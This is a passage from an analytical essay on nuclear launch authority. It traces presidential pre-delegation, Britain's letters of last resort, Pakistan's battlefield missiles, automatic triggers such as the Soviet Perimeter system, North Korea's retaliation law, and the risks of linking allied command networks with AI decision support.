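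The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a longer argument that December. Eisenhower asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want to grow into a major war. He could imagine hitting Chinese bases that threatened American forces, but not "Chungking with big weapons". His deputy defense secretary, Donald Quarles, answered that the paper set out only principles, and that each commander would receive separate instructions for the president to approve. Eisenhower did not sign the paper that day but kept it to study.

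He was right that no list of conditions could cover everything. Lay had already found gaps in the draft. It seemed to count a single submarine entering a major American port as an "attack", though elsewhere it reserved that word for a major assault threatening the country's security. It also let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. Lay also noticed that a commander with long-range weapons could strike attacking forces inside the Soviet bloc in the name of defence, which would be hard to tell apart from retaliation. The 1964 rules dealt with part of this last problem by keeping the reply to an attack overseas away from Soviet territory.

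Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more about the allies. A nuclear weapon that a commander in Europe fired in self-defence might well explode on an ally's soil. Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. He also thought the president's personal control was a great political advantage, though he did not press the point. His own advisers had been more open to pre-delegation a year earlier, when *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 1957) recommended that he accept it for the SAC commander if a nuclear attack cut off communication with the president.

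The compromise made the authority subject to any agreement with the country concerned, and the State Department would try to revise agreements that stopped American forces from defending themselves. To prevent leaks, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. But the air-defence authority was already public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, the air defence commander, had told *U.S. News and World Report* that he could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft without asking anyone.

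In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to the Pentagon that he wanted someone to brief the commanders in person, so that they would all be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the rules. Burr thinks Eisenhower accepted the remaining risk because he trusted those few officers and did not believe Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves. Both judgments were about particular people, but the instructions remained in force after he left office.

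### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

On the day before the 1961 inauguration, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed John F. Kennedy a book of the existing advance authorizations. Their stated purpose, according to Burr (2020) in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, was to ensure that the United States "could not be caught by surprise". Eleven days later, Bundy warned Kennedy in writing that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and was unable to reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes the warning and notes that Kennedy left the instructions in place anyway. They were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

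Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, came to agree with Bundy. In January 1963 he told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. That autumn Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, spoke publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to correct the statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never did.

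Johnson narrowed the instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance", in October 1968. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with the President* (1968), his new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, told him that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing when an attack came. Clifford proposed that the response could target either country but not both, and that it could be limited, since the attack might be small or accidental. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Two documents would replace the one, with the second summarising nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and added, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes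 the next day.

The appeal of pre-delegation over a machine is that an officer on the spot can see what has happened and fit the response to it. The word "ordered" in the notes suggests that something had gone wrong since 1959. Under the old Furtherance orders, a surviving commander who knew that China had done nothing would still have had instructions to attack it. These instructions are hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which mentions retaliation only against the Soviet Union. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) leaves open which war plan Clifford was describing and why the change took so long.

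Most of what happened afterwards is secret. Feaver and Geers cite a reported plan to revoke at least some of the authority in 1976, while Blair's studies indicate that it lasted into the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told reporters that parts of it still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2017 email in which Strategic Command's lawyers base launch authority on the laws about who may exercise the president's powers. That sounds more like succession than pre-delegation, but the lawyers would not necessarily have mentioned secret instructions in an email about the legal basis.

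### Britain's letters and Pakistan's short-range missiles

British prime ministers prepare for decapitation by writing a "letter of last resort" by hand to the commander of a missile submarine, with instructions for what to do in a nuclear war. The letter stays locked in a safe and, according to Feaver and Geers, is presumably destroyed unread. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander.

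The letter is much narrower than Eisenhower's instructions. It applies only if the British government has been destroyed, and the commander of a hidden submarine can take days to confirm this. He does not have to decide within minutes whether a torpedo attack is "major". But he too must infer the end of his government largely from silence, and one of the checks is said to be whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

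The letters also offer an answer to a problem Eisenhower never solved. A secret arrangement can ensure retaliation, but it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and publishing the details helps the enemy defeat it. The existence of the British letters is public, but only the prime minister needs to know their contents. A prime minister can even forbid retaliation without weakening deterrence, as long as the contents stay secret.

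In Pakistan, the argument for advance authority rests more on the risk of losing the weapons than on the risk of losing the leader. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it presents as a deterrent to a quick conventional invasion by India. At that range, the missile has to be near the fighting to be useful. Critics argue that Indian troops could overrun the launchers or jam their communications within hours, so Pakistan would have to give local commanders launch authority early in a war or accept that the missiles might never fire. Pakistani officials reply that the National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders under the prime minister, keeps control of every nuclear weapon at all times.

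Both claims could be true in peacetime. The critics are concerned with what happens once the launchers move forward, and no declassified Pakistani instructions settle that question. If the critics are right, Pakistan would be delegating under worse conditions than Eisenhower did, to more junior officers who were close to a confused battle and about to lose their weapons. Eisenhower worried about an admiral overreacting to two torpedoes, and officers in a missile battery with tanks approaching would have a stronger reason to fire.

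### Cyber operations

Feaver and Geers went back to the nuclear documents because they thought American leaders would soon face Eisenhower's problem in computer networks. Cyber attacks are fast and usually exploit a weakness the defender did not know about, and few political leaders understand the technology. By the time the president understood what was happening, the damage would be done and the attack might have changed form. Even a commander could be too slow, so Feaver and Geers suggest that the nearest cyber equivalent of pre-delegation may be an automated response.

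They are still more sceptical about cyber pre-delegation than about the nuclear kind. A ballistic missile has "a return address", whereas most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer whose owner had nothing to do with the attack. The stakes are also lower. Presidents accepted the risks of nuclear pre-delegation because without it the country might have been destroyed and unable to retaliate, and no known cyber attack has come close to causing such destruction. Surprise is an argument against delegation as well as for it. If the next attack can't be predicted, it is impossible to write precise conditions for the response, so the authority would have to be looser than Eisenhower's and go to more junior people.

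Feaver and Geers propose a solution that resembles his distinction between air defence and retaliation. Defenders could block an attack without knowing who was behind it. When malicious code turned up in the systems of US Central Command in 2008, the Pentagon never established precisely who was responsible, but it could still ban USB flash drives worldwide. Significant retaliation would require defenders to positively identify the attacker. A counterstrike on the computer sending the attack falls between the two. Feaver and Geers would consider allowing one in advance only if nothing else could stop a grievous attack on the United States, and they would start with the mildest measure that works. Defenders would first discard the hostile traffic, then stop the malicious program on the other machine, and shut the machine down only as a last resort, because it might also be running a hospital.

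A classified American directive, quoted in The Week's *What's an 'emergency cyber action'?*, already granted a similar power. It let the defense secretary and some agency heads take "Emergency Cyber Actions" against an imminent or ongoing attack when circumstances did not allow them to get the president's approval first. This test is close to Eisenhower's, but the authority stayed mostly with civilians. An article from NDU Press (2018), the National Defense University's publisher, argued for giving operational commanders such authority too, but conceded that blanket authority to attack would be risky.

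The law review article *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* objects that delegating below the defense secretary moves control of war from civilians to the military, and that lower-level officials are generally less sensitive to foreign policy concerns. It predicts that faster warfare will increase the pressure to delegate, which may eventually lead presidents to hand some of these decisions to AI systems.

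## The case for automatic triggers

Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders were already conditional, but an officer had to judge whether the conditions were met. With an automatic trigger, a machine checks them instead.

Most triggers have the same parts. A person arms the trigger, which limits the hours during which it can misfire. Sensors measure physical quantities, such as an object's speed or a blast's pressure, and a rule combines the readings that pass a threshold. The trigger may also delay the action and let a person cancel it.

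The rule for combining detector reports affects both sides of the always/never dilemma, and its effect can be calculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trigger uses three explosion detectors. During a crisis, each has a 1% chance of reporting an explosion that did not happen and a 10% chance of missing a real one.

| Rule | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of missing a real explosion |
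|---|---|---|
| Any one detector is enough | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

These figures assume that the detectors fail independently. A common-cause error, in which one fault or event makes several apparently separate sources wrong in the same way, removes most of the protection. If a single power surge could set off all three detectors, requiring all three to agree would be little safer than relying on one.

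American missile silos already have a launch delay with a veto. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, explains that a single two-person crew can "vote" to launch all fifty missiles in its squadron. A timer then runs for at least thirty minutes, and the missiles fire when it expires unless another crew has vetoed the vote. The designers wanted the squadron to be able to launch even if an attack had killed the other four crews. People start the sequence, but the missiles then fire if no veto arrives, whether the other crews agree, are dead or have lost their connection.

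### Ships and air-defence batteries

Few people object to the automatic trigger in Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects American warships. According to the U.S. Navy, the gun can carry out every step by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed. Its range is roughly a mile, which a missile flying at the speed of sound covers in under five seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as made for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times".

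Aegis, the radar and missile system on larger American warships, gives its crew more choice. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre says the crew write rules for which tracks count as threats and decide how much of the response to automate. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. Patriot, a ground-based system, also has an automatic mode for incoming missiles.

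Militaries accept these triggers because the target is normally a missile with nobody aboard, the defended area is small, and a person would react too slowly. The worst likely error is limited but not trivial. Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Engineers can also test the whole chain, from sensor to interception, by firing at drones and practice missiles.

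American policy allows such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy does not require a person to authorise every engagement, although an Army colonel working on drone defence said in 2021 that it did. DefenseScoop reported that weapons defending bases and crewed vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons go through. The policy directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not restrict the automated cyber responses that Feaver and Geers foresaw.

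Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, relies on part of this reasoning. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning. A modern solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites need one minute to detect it and the interceptor needs 90 seconds to reach it, 30 seconds remain for a decision. That is too little time to reach the president, and probably too little for a duty officer to do more than approve the system's recommendation. The case for automation is weaker for interceptors that hit warheads later in flight, because there is more time to decide.

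Orbital interceptors would still be aimed at missiles, and people would still be too slow to respond, but the defended area would be large. A false trigger on a ship sends shells into the sea nearby, but one in orbit could destroy a Russian or Chinese space rocket, perhaps with a crew aboard, above that country's own territory. That could start a crisis, though it would be a much smaller error than launching a nuclear missile.

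### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a trigger for nuclear retaliation. Work began in 1974 and the system first went on active duty in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student paper that relies heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. By 1985, Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could destroy Moscow within six minutes.

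The best-known early public account is Blair's *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (October 1993), which describes what Russian designers and operators told him and American officials partly confirmed. Blair reconstructed a test held on 13 November 1984 that had looked to American intelligence like two ordinary missile launches 40 minutes apart.

In a real crisis, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, would first send a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and receiving it arms the bunker. Instruments there register nearby nuclear explosions and any break in communications with the general staff. If both occur, the equipment assembles a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets fly over the missile fields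 for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below fire without any action by their local crews. In the 1984 test, a rocket from southern Russia relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

Bypassing the local crews solved a problem Soviet commanders had seen in exercises. According to Beudot, many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. Calling to check might prevent a war in other circumstances, but after a decapitating strike nobody would be left at headquarters to answer.

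Informed accounts disagree about what the crew does before the command rockets launch. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In an interview quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, Hoffman described three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker who "would have to decide whether to launch" the rockets. He also reported that Soviet planners had considered a crewless version and rejected it.

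Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, gave a fuller account to Nicholas Thompson for *Wired* in 2009. If the sensors detected an explosion but the line to the general staff still worked, the system would shut down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the line was dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

| Part of the trigger | What Perimeter reportedly has | State of the evidence |
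|---|---|---|
| Arming | A message from the top, sent in a crisis | Blair, Hoffman and Yarynich agree |
| Sensors | Detectors of light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure | They agree that it detects explosions, but the thresholds are secret |
| Rule | Explosions, lost contact with leaders and advance permission | They agree |
| Delay | 15 minutes to an hour while contact lasts | Yarynich's account |
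| Last step before launch | Action by a small duty crew | They agree that a crew exists but not on whether it decides |
| Action | Command rockets that broadcast the launch order | They agree, and the 1984 test supports them |
| Cancelling | Shutdown while contact lasts, or refusal by the crew | Mostly Yarynich's account |

Blair and Hoffman may have been describing the same crew. Turning a key is a decision, rather than a "mechanical procedure", only if the officer might not turn it. Yarynich called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in retaliating when half the globe was already in ruins. Hoffman suspected that well-drilled officers would simply press the button. No public evidence shows how Soviet officers trained for this moment, so even knowing how Perimeter was wired would not tell us how automatic it was in practice.

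However the crew behaves, a general would need a working line to the bunker to call off a mistaken launch, but Perimeter moves towards a launch only when that line is dead.

Less is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Trump, who announced in response that he had moved two submarines. Neither Karakaev nor Medvedev said whether Russia had replaced the 1980s sensors or kept the crew.

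### The American rockets

The United States had similar rockets but no automatic trigger, so they could only repeat an order that somebody had already given. From 1963 to 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System could launch a radio transmitter over the missile fields to broadcast an order. Blair's 2014 article describes the system's later form, which had six rockets in Missouri. An airborne command post would send the launch order to the missile crews, and some of them would read it aloud into a recorder in the rocket and then fire the rocket.

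A current procedure has led to rumours of an American dead hand. Every six hours, crews are prompted to send their missiles a stand-down command. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the missiles begin monitoring for orders from a command aircraft. According to The War Zone, the missiles still need a valid launch code, and any other crew can respond to the prompt.

Blair pointed out in a 1993 article that American generals with pre-delegated authority could order retaliation under much the same conditions as Perimeter, namely signs of nuclear explosions on American soil and lost contact with national leaders. The Soviet leadership found pre-delegation unacceptable because it wanted to keep control at the centre, and instead trusted a machine and a few officers in a bunker to apply similar tests.

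### Why a government might give up the choice

A country that has just been destroyed gains nothing by destroying its attacker, so the attacker may hope that any surviving president or general will hesitate. A machine that will retaliate regardless removes that hope.

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a computer connected to hundreds of sensors and to a device that could destroy all human life. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. His machine might do well on all of these except control. He rejected it for its lack of control, since a single failure of deterrence would kill everyone. He used the example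 to show that a deterrent can be too strong.

The economist Thomas Schelling offered a less extreme version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, also published in 1960. A government can make a terrible threat believable by giving up its ability to back down, but it can also threaten only a risk of disaster. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It works because "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". For example, a government that puts its forces on alert in a crisis makes accidental war more likely, which gives both sides a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

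A government can use an automatic trigger to make two kinds of threat. A reliable trigger commits the government to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Arming an unreliable one also creates a risk for both countries, which may persuade an opponent to give way in a smaller dispute.

A reliable trigger is supposed to deter an attack by making retaliation more likely. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from a strike that went unanswered and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative whenever *p* is above about 9%. If a decapitating strike would cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, the expected value of attacking is +4.5 units. With a trigger that raises the chance to 90%, it falls to −89. This assumes that the attacker believes in the trigger and weighs the consequences calmly. Researchers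 have tested experimentally whether automation makes such threats more effective.

Perimeter fits this argument poorly, because the Soviet Union did not announce it, and a secret trigger cannot deter. Its defenders, including Yarynich, have argued instead that it gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. Under launch on warning, a leader has only minutes to decide, but with Perimeter he could arm the system and do nothing. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and no launch, and if it was true, retaliation would come from the bunker after his death. Beudot adds that the system helped ageing leaders such as Konstantin Chernenko, who spent most of his time in office in hospital.

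This is a good argument for a trigger that replaces launch on warning. But according to Blair's 2014 article, the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning as well. Perimeter could relieve the pressure only if the leader trusted it enough not to launch on warning.

In August 2019 two retired American officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the *War on the Rocks* article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons might leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed an American system based on artificial intelligence that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses chosen beforehand. They restated the case in March 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, as Russia and China continued to develop their nuclear forces. According to The War Zone, the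 US military is not publicly pursuing the idea and is instead working on more resilient communications and replacement command aircraft.

Perimeter waits for explosions, but Lowther and McGiffin emphasised speed, so their system might have to respond before any weapon landed. It would then depend on warning data, as launch on warning does. A version that waited for confirmed explosions would avoid many false alarms, but it could not save the silo missiles.

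### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea is the only country whose published law promises automatic nuclear retaliation. Under its September 2022 law, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack places the command system for its nuclear forces "in danger". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance" and reads the clause as a warning against trying to kill Kim Jong Un. South Korea's war plans include strikes on the North's leadership.

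The law does not specify who or what would start the strike. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, expected people to do it. For example, a senior party official might release the weapons by confirming that Kim was dead. In the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses wrote that reading the clause as delegating launch authority was possibly "excessive". He thought it pointed to a system like Perimeter, but he expected North Korea to build one only in the long term and described the country's early warning as weak.

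The constitution that North Korea revised in March 2026 supports Panda's reading. South Korea released a text in May, and the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89 as saying that Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, "may also delegate" the use of nuclear weapons to the body that commands the nuclear forces. The institute's own commentary uses "should", which would make delegation closer to a duty, but 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also uses "may". 38 North thinks the article probably puts into public law an arrangement that had existed for years. Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (2026) reports that North Korea published the official text in November, confirming the earlier reports of Kim's expanded powers.

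Some coverage confused the two documents. In May 2026 Fox News reported that the revision set out how to retaliate if North Korea's leaders were killed, but Article 89 does not provide for an automatic strike, and the wording Fox quoted closely matches the 2022 law.

"Automatic" in the 2022 law therefore most likely means a standing order to people. This is stricter than the authority Eisenhower gave his commanders, because "shall be launched" leaves an obedient officer no choice once the condition holds. But the condition, that a command system is "in danger", is vague. An ordinary air raid or a cyber attack on a communications centre might qualify. Officers who cannot reach Kim would have to decide whether it does, and they would have a strong incentive not to look disloyal.

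### Submarines and unforeseen events

Critics of a nuclear trigger reply that even a successful decapitation strike is already unlikely to prevent retaliation, because of missile submarines. These form the core of America's ability to strike back, according to The War Zone. In the calculation above, if submarines raised the chance of retaliation to 60%, attacking would already be worth −56 units. A trigger would lower that value further, but it could also misfire. If submarines have already reduced the chance of an attack to 1 in 100,000 a year, a trigger that prevents every attack but misfires once in 10,000 years makes nuclear war ten times more likely.

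Supporters of a trigger can answer that a submarine still needs an order, which a government whose leaders have been killed cannot send. Britain solves that problem with letters of last resort, which are written in advance and locked aboard each submarine for its commander to open, and submarines can wait while their commanders confirm that the government is gone. The supporters' argument is stronger for countries whose submarines are few, noisy or usually in port. North Korea has more reason to want a trigger than the United States does, and probably less ability to build a safe one.

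Submarines do not answer the other objection, that designers can prepare a trigger only for events they have thought of. In February 2013 an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT, about that of a large nuclear warhead. It produced a bright flash, a blast wave that broke windows across the region, and a tremor. These effects would have given three of the four kinds of detector attributed to Perimeter something to register, and only the absence of radiation would have distinguished the event from a nuclear explosion. Designers can add a radiation test to rule out asteroids, but they have to imagine an event before they can add a test for it.

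Even a real nuclear explosion does not reveal who attacked. Soviet leaders feared China as well as the United States, and a detector near Moscow could not have shown whose warhead had exploded. The missiles would have flown to targets chosen in advance. Clark Clifford found the same defect in the American orders of 1968, which required commanders to attack both the Soviet Union and China, and he could correct it by rewriting the orders. A trigger's designers could also write a separate plan for each enemy, but the trigger would then need sensors that could identify the attacker after much of the warning system had been destroyed.

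Arming the trigger only in a crisis reduces both dangers, since an asteroid or a stray warhead is unlikely to arrive in the few days when it is on. But a trigger that is off in peacetime gives no protection against a surprise attack then. Leaving it on all the time would cover that case, but any unusual event over several decades could set it off. The Soviets compromised by arming Perimeter late and keeping three officers in the bunker. If those officers could refuse to launch, Perimeter was closer to pre-delegation than to Kahn's machine, and junior officers held the authority that Eisenhower had wanted to limit to six or seven commanders.

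## The case for linking allied command systems, and how the links can fail

Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter each served a single government. Allies must also decide how closely to link their command systems, so that one country's radar can warn another and its missiles can defend both. Militaries call this interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and orders and to act together.

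Allies that share radar data can get earlier warning of a missile. The horizon limits ground radars, so a country may detect a missile late in its flight, while an ally closer to the launch site detects it early. In a hypothetical eight-minute flight, if the defender's radar detects the missile after six minutes and the ally's after two, sharing the data raises the warning time from two minutes to six. Networked radars can also use one another's transmissions to locate an object faster and more precisely, as Posey and Stenzel (2024) point out in *Technology and Trust*. Earlier warning helps with both halves of the always/never dilemma, because it gives leaders more time to respond and to discover a mistake.

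Sharing data also helps allies use their interceptors more efficiently, because a commander who can see what every ship is tracking can assign each one a different target. Without shared data, two ships may both fire at the first incoming missile and ignore the second.

With the same picture, friendly forces can also stay out of one another's way. In Afghanistan, more than three dozen countries at first used separate computer networks, which made it hard to coordinate artillery strikes. NATO then built a shared network that carried battlefield information from headquarters to units in the field. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes this case and points to a political benefit of acting together, since the public is more likely to see a military action as justified when several countries take part. When a country without nuclear weapons visibly plans and trains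 with a nuclear-armed ally, it also gains evidence that the ally would defend it.

### What the links carry

The oldest links are tactical data links, radio networks that ships, aircraft and ground units use to share "tracks", which are records of an object's position, course and identity. Link 11 dates from the 1960s and carries 2.4 kilobits per second. Link 16, from the 1980s, carries up to 115, which is enough for tracks but not for good video. Gilli and Gilli (2025) give these figures in *Appraising the State of Play of C4ISR Infrastructure within NATO*, a paper from a Microsoft-funded project. They also say that several European drones cannot use Link 16, and that a quarter of the data exchanges in NATO's 2024 air patrols over the Baltic needed manual workarounds, though they give no source for the last figure.

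Allies share missile warning too. Besides the joint command at NORAD, a British radar station at Fylingdales supplies warning data to both London and Washington, and since December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea have exchanged data on North Korean missiles in real time. NATO owns some radar aircraft and surveillance drones, but Gilli and Gilli estimate that the United States provides 80% of the alliance's space-based capabilities for command and surveillance, so most members largely receive data rather than supply it.

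The most ambitious American programme is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The Pentagon conceived it in 2019 and added "Combined" in 2023 to signal that allies were part of the plan. It is meant to connect existing command systems so that AI or simpler automation can match each target with the most suitable weapon from any participating service or country. Posey and Stenzel compare this to how Uber matches drivers with passengers. In an early exercise that Lin-Greenberg describes, a sensor in space detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent a second platform to look, and AI then chose a nearby destroyer to attack the ship and sent the destroyer its position.

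NATO bought its own decision-support software in 2025. Maven Smart System NATO, supplied by the American company Palantir, combines data from the alliance's aircraft, drones and other sources for its senior headquarters.

These programmes affect nuclear decisions, though none of them exists to launch nuclear weapons. They do so because they shape what leaders believe about a war in progress, and because conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share sensors.

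### One mistake on many screens

Suppose a Polish radar mistakes a flock of birds for a cruise missile and puts the track on the network. Screens in Germany, in Denmark and on an American destroyer now show a missile. An officer who calls the other three for confirmation will hear that they have it too, although only one radar has detected anything. Lin-Greenberg warns that flawed data from one member can cascade through an alliance's operations.

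In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider worries less about single sensors, arguing that when many sensors cover an area, software can compare their readings and discard the odd one. That should work for the birds if other radars cover the same sky and the software can tell an independent detection from a copy. It would not work if someone altered the data at the hub that collects all the readings. Schneider considers such manipulation more likely and more dangerous than an attack that shuts a hub down, because operators who discover it may stop trusting anything on their screens.

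Allies protect their networks unequally, and Lin-Greenberg expects rivals to go after shared data where the defences are weakest. Rivals may also be able to trick people instead of breaking into a computer. In 2019 criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and persuaded an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. An officer who has never met the allied general being impersonated would be easier to fool than that employee.

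Governments can protect themselves by sharing less, as the United States did with South Vietnam for fear of communist sympathisers in its ally's intelligence services, but they lose some of the benefit of sharing. Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several countries run a calculation on their combined data without showing one another their own data. But it could also hide a corrupted input from the allies best placed to notice it.

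Accurate data can also mislead if two countries attach different rules to it. One air force might label an aircraft "hostile" when it ignores radio calls, while another might first send a pilot to look at it. A missile battery that receives the label without the rule could fire at an aircraft that its own government would have wanted checked. NATO has 1,149 standardisation agreements to prevent such confusion, according to Posey and Stenzel, but members also impose "caveats", national limits on what their forces may do or what data they may share. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* notes that the alliance has agreed principles for AI but has no way to enforce standards. Allied publics also differ. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, so an American system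 might be unwelcome in the countries it was meant to defend.

An ally's automatic weapon can also draw other governments into a war. If an American warship in its most automatic mode used a track from a Danish radar to shoot down a Russian patrol aircraft over the Baltic, and Russia responded by bombing the radar, Denmark would be at war because of a ship setting that no Danish official controlled. If a human had to approve the shot, somebody could telephone Copenhagen first, though perhaps not in time.

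The greatest nuclear danger comes from channels that carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. In a conventional war, an enemy has good reason to disable the satellites that help its opponent shoot down missiles. If the same satellites also warn of nuclear attack, disabling them looks like preparation for one. The nuclear scholar James Acton, whom Schneider quotes, says both sides in an American war with China or Russia could have "strong incentives" to attack such dual-use systems. Alliances add to the danger because the more European forces depend on American satellites in a conventional war, the more an enemy gains by attacking those satellites.

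Schneider thinks the design of the network determines how bad a failure would be. A few large hubs are efficient and easy to control, but they make tempting targets. If conventional forces also use them, an attack on them is the most likely way for an unintended nuclear war to start. Many small centres with several paths between them would survive an attack better, but they cost more and work more slowly. When conventional and nuclear forces share them, their complexity also makes accidents more likely. She considers small, separate networks the safest option but also the most expensive, which may explain why governments keep building hubs.

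### Time and trust

Lin-Greenberg argues that allies need time and trust to make decisions together, and that AI threatens both. They need time because each government has its own interests and voters, so they usually have to negotiate a compromise. In the 1970s NATO expected the Soviet bloc to need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave allied leaders about a week to agree on a response. After Soviet forces modernised, the estimate fell to 14 days and leaders had only four days to agree. AI could leave allies even less time by finding enemy movements sooner and by speeding up the enemy's operations.

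A government that learns of an attack earlier has longer to think about it, as with the shared radar, so finding movements sooner does not necessarily leave less time. Lin-Greenberg has in mind targets that soon disappear, such as a missile launcher leaving its garrison. If AI detects a launcher that will be out of reach in twenty minutes, the allies have twenty minutes to agree on whether to destroy it, whereas without AI they would never have known about it. The pressure to decide quickly therefore comes mostly from chances to strike first, which allies can choose not to take.

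Trust suffers because allies may be unable to find out why a program reached its conclusion. A Spanish general who receives a warning from American-made software might not know which country's data produced it or how the model weighed that data. Allies may also differ in how readily they believe the warning. In a 2018 survey, 13% of Japanese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans and 43% of Turks, though attitudes may well have changed since. An enemy could further damage trust between allies with a forged video in which one leader threatens to abandon another.

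Lin-Greenberg recommends giving commanders more authority in advance. NATO did so after its warning time shrank in the 1970s. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire interceptors at missiles heading for Europe, because the missiles would land before allied governments could meet. He concedes that junior officers might use force in ways their governments did not want, and that an enemy would have more people it could try to deceive.

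Kunertova (2026) makes a similar recommendation in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She wants NATO to agree on what would trigger a response and to delegate authority for cases where time is short. The experts she consulted in interviews and a closed workshop thought the weakest part of a military AI system was its users, who are open to phishing and to their own biases and may lose skills as machines take over their tasks. They ranked the data and algorithms next, and the computing hardware seemed safest to them.

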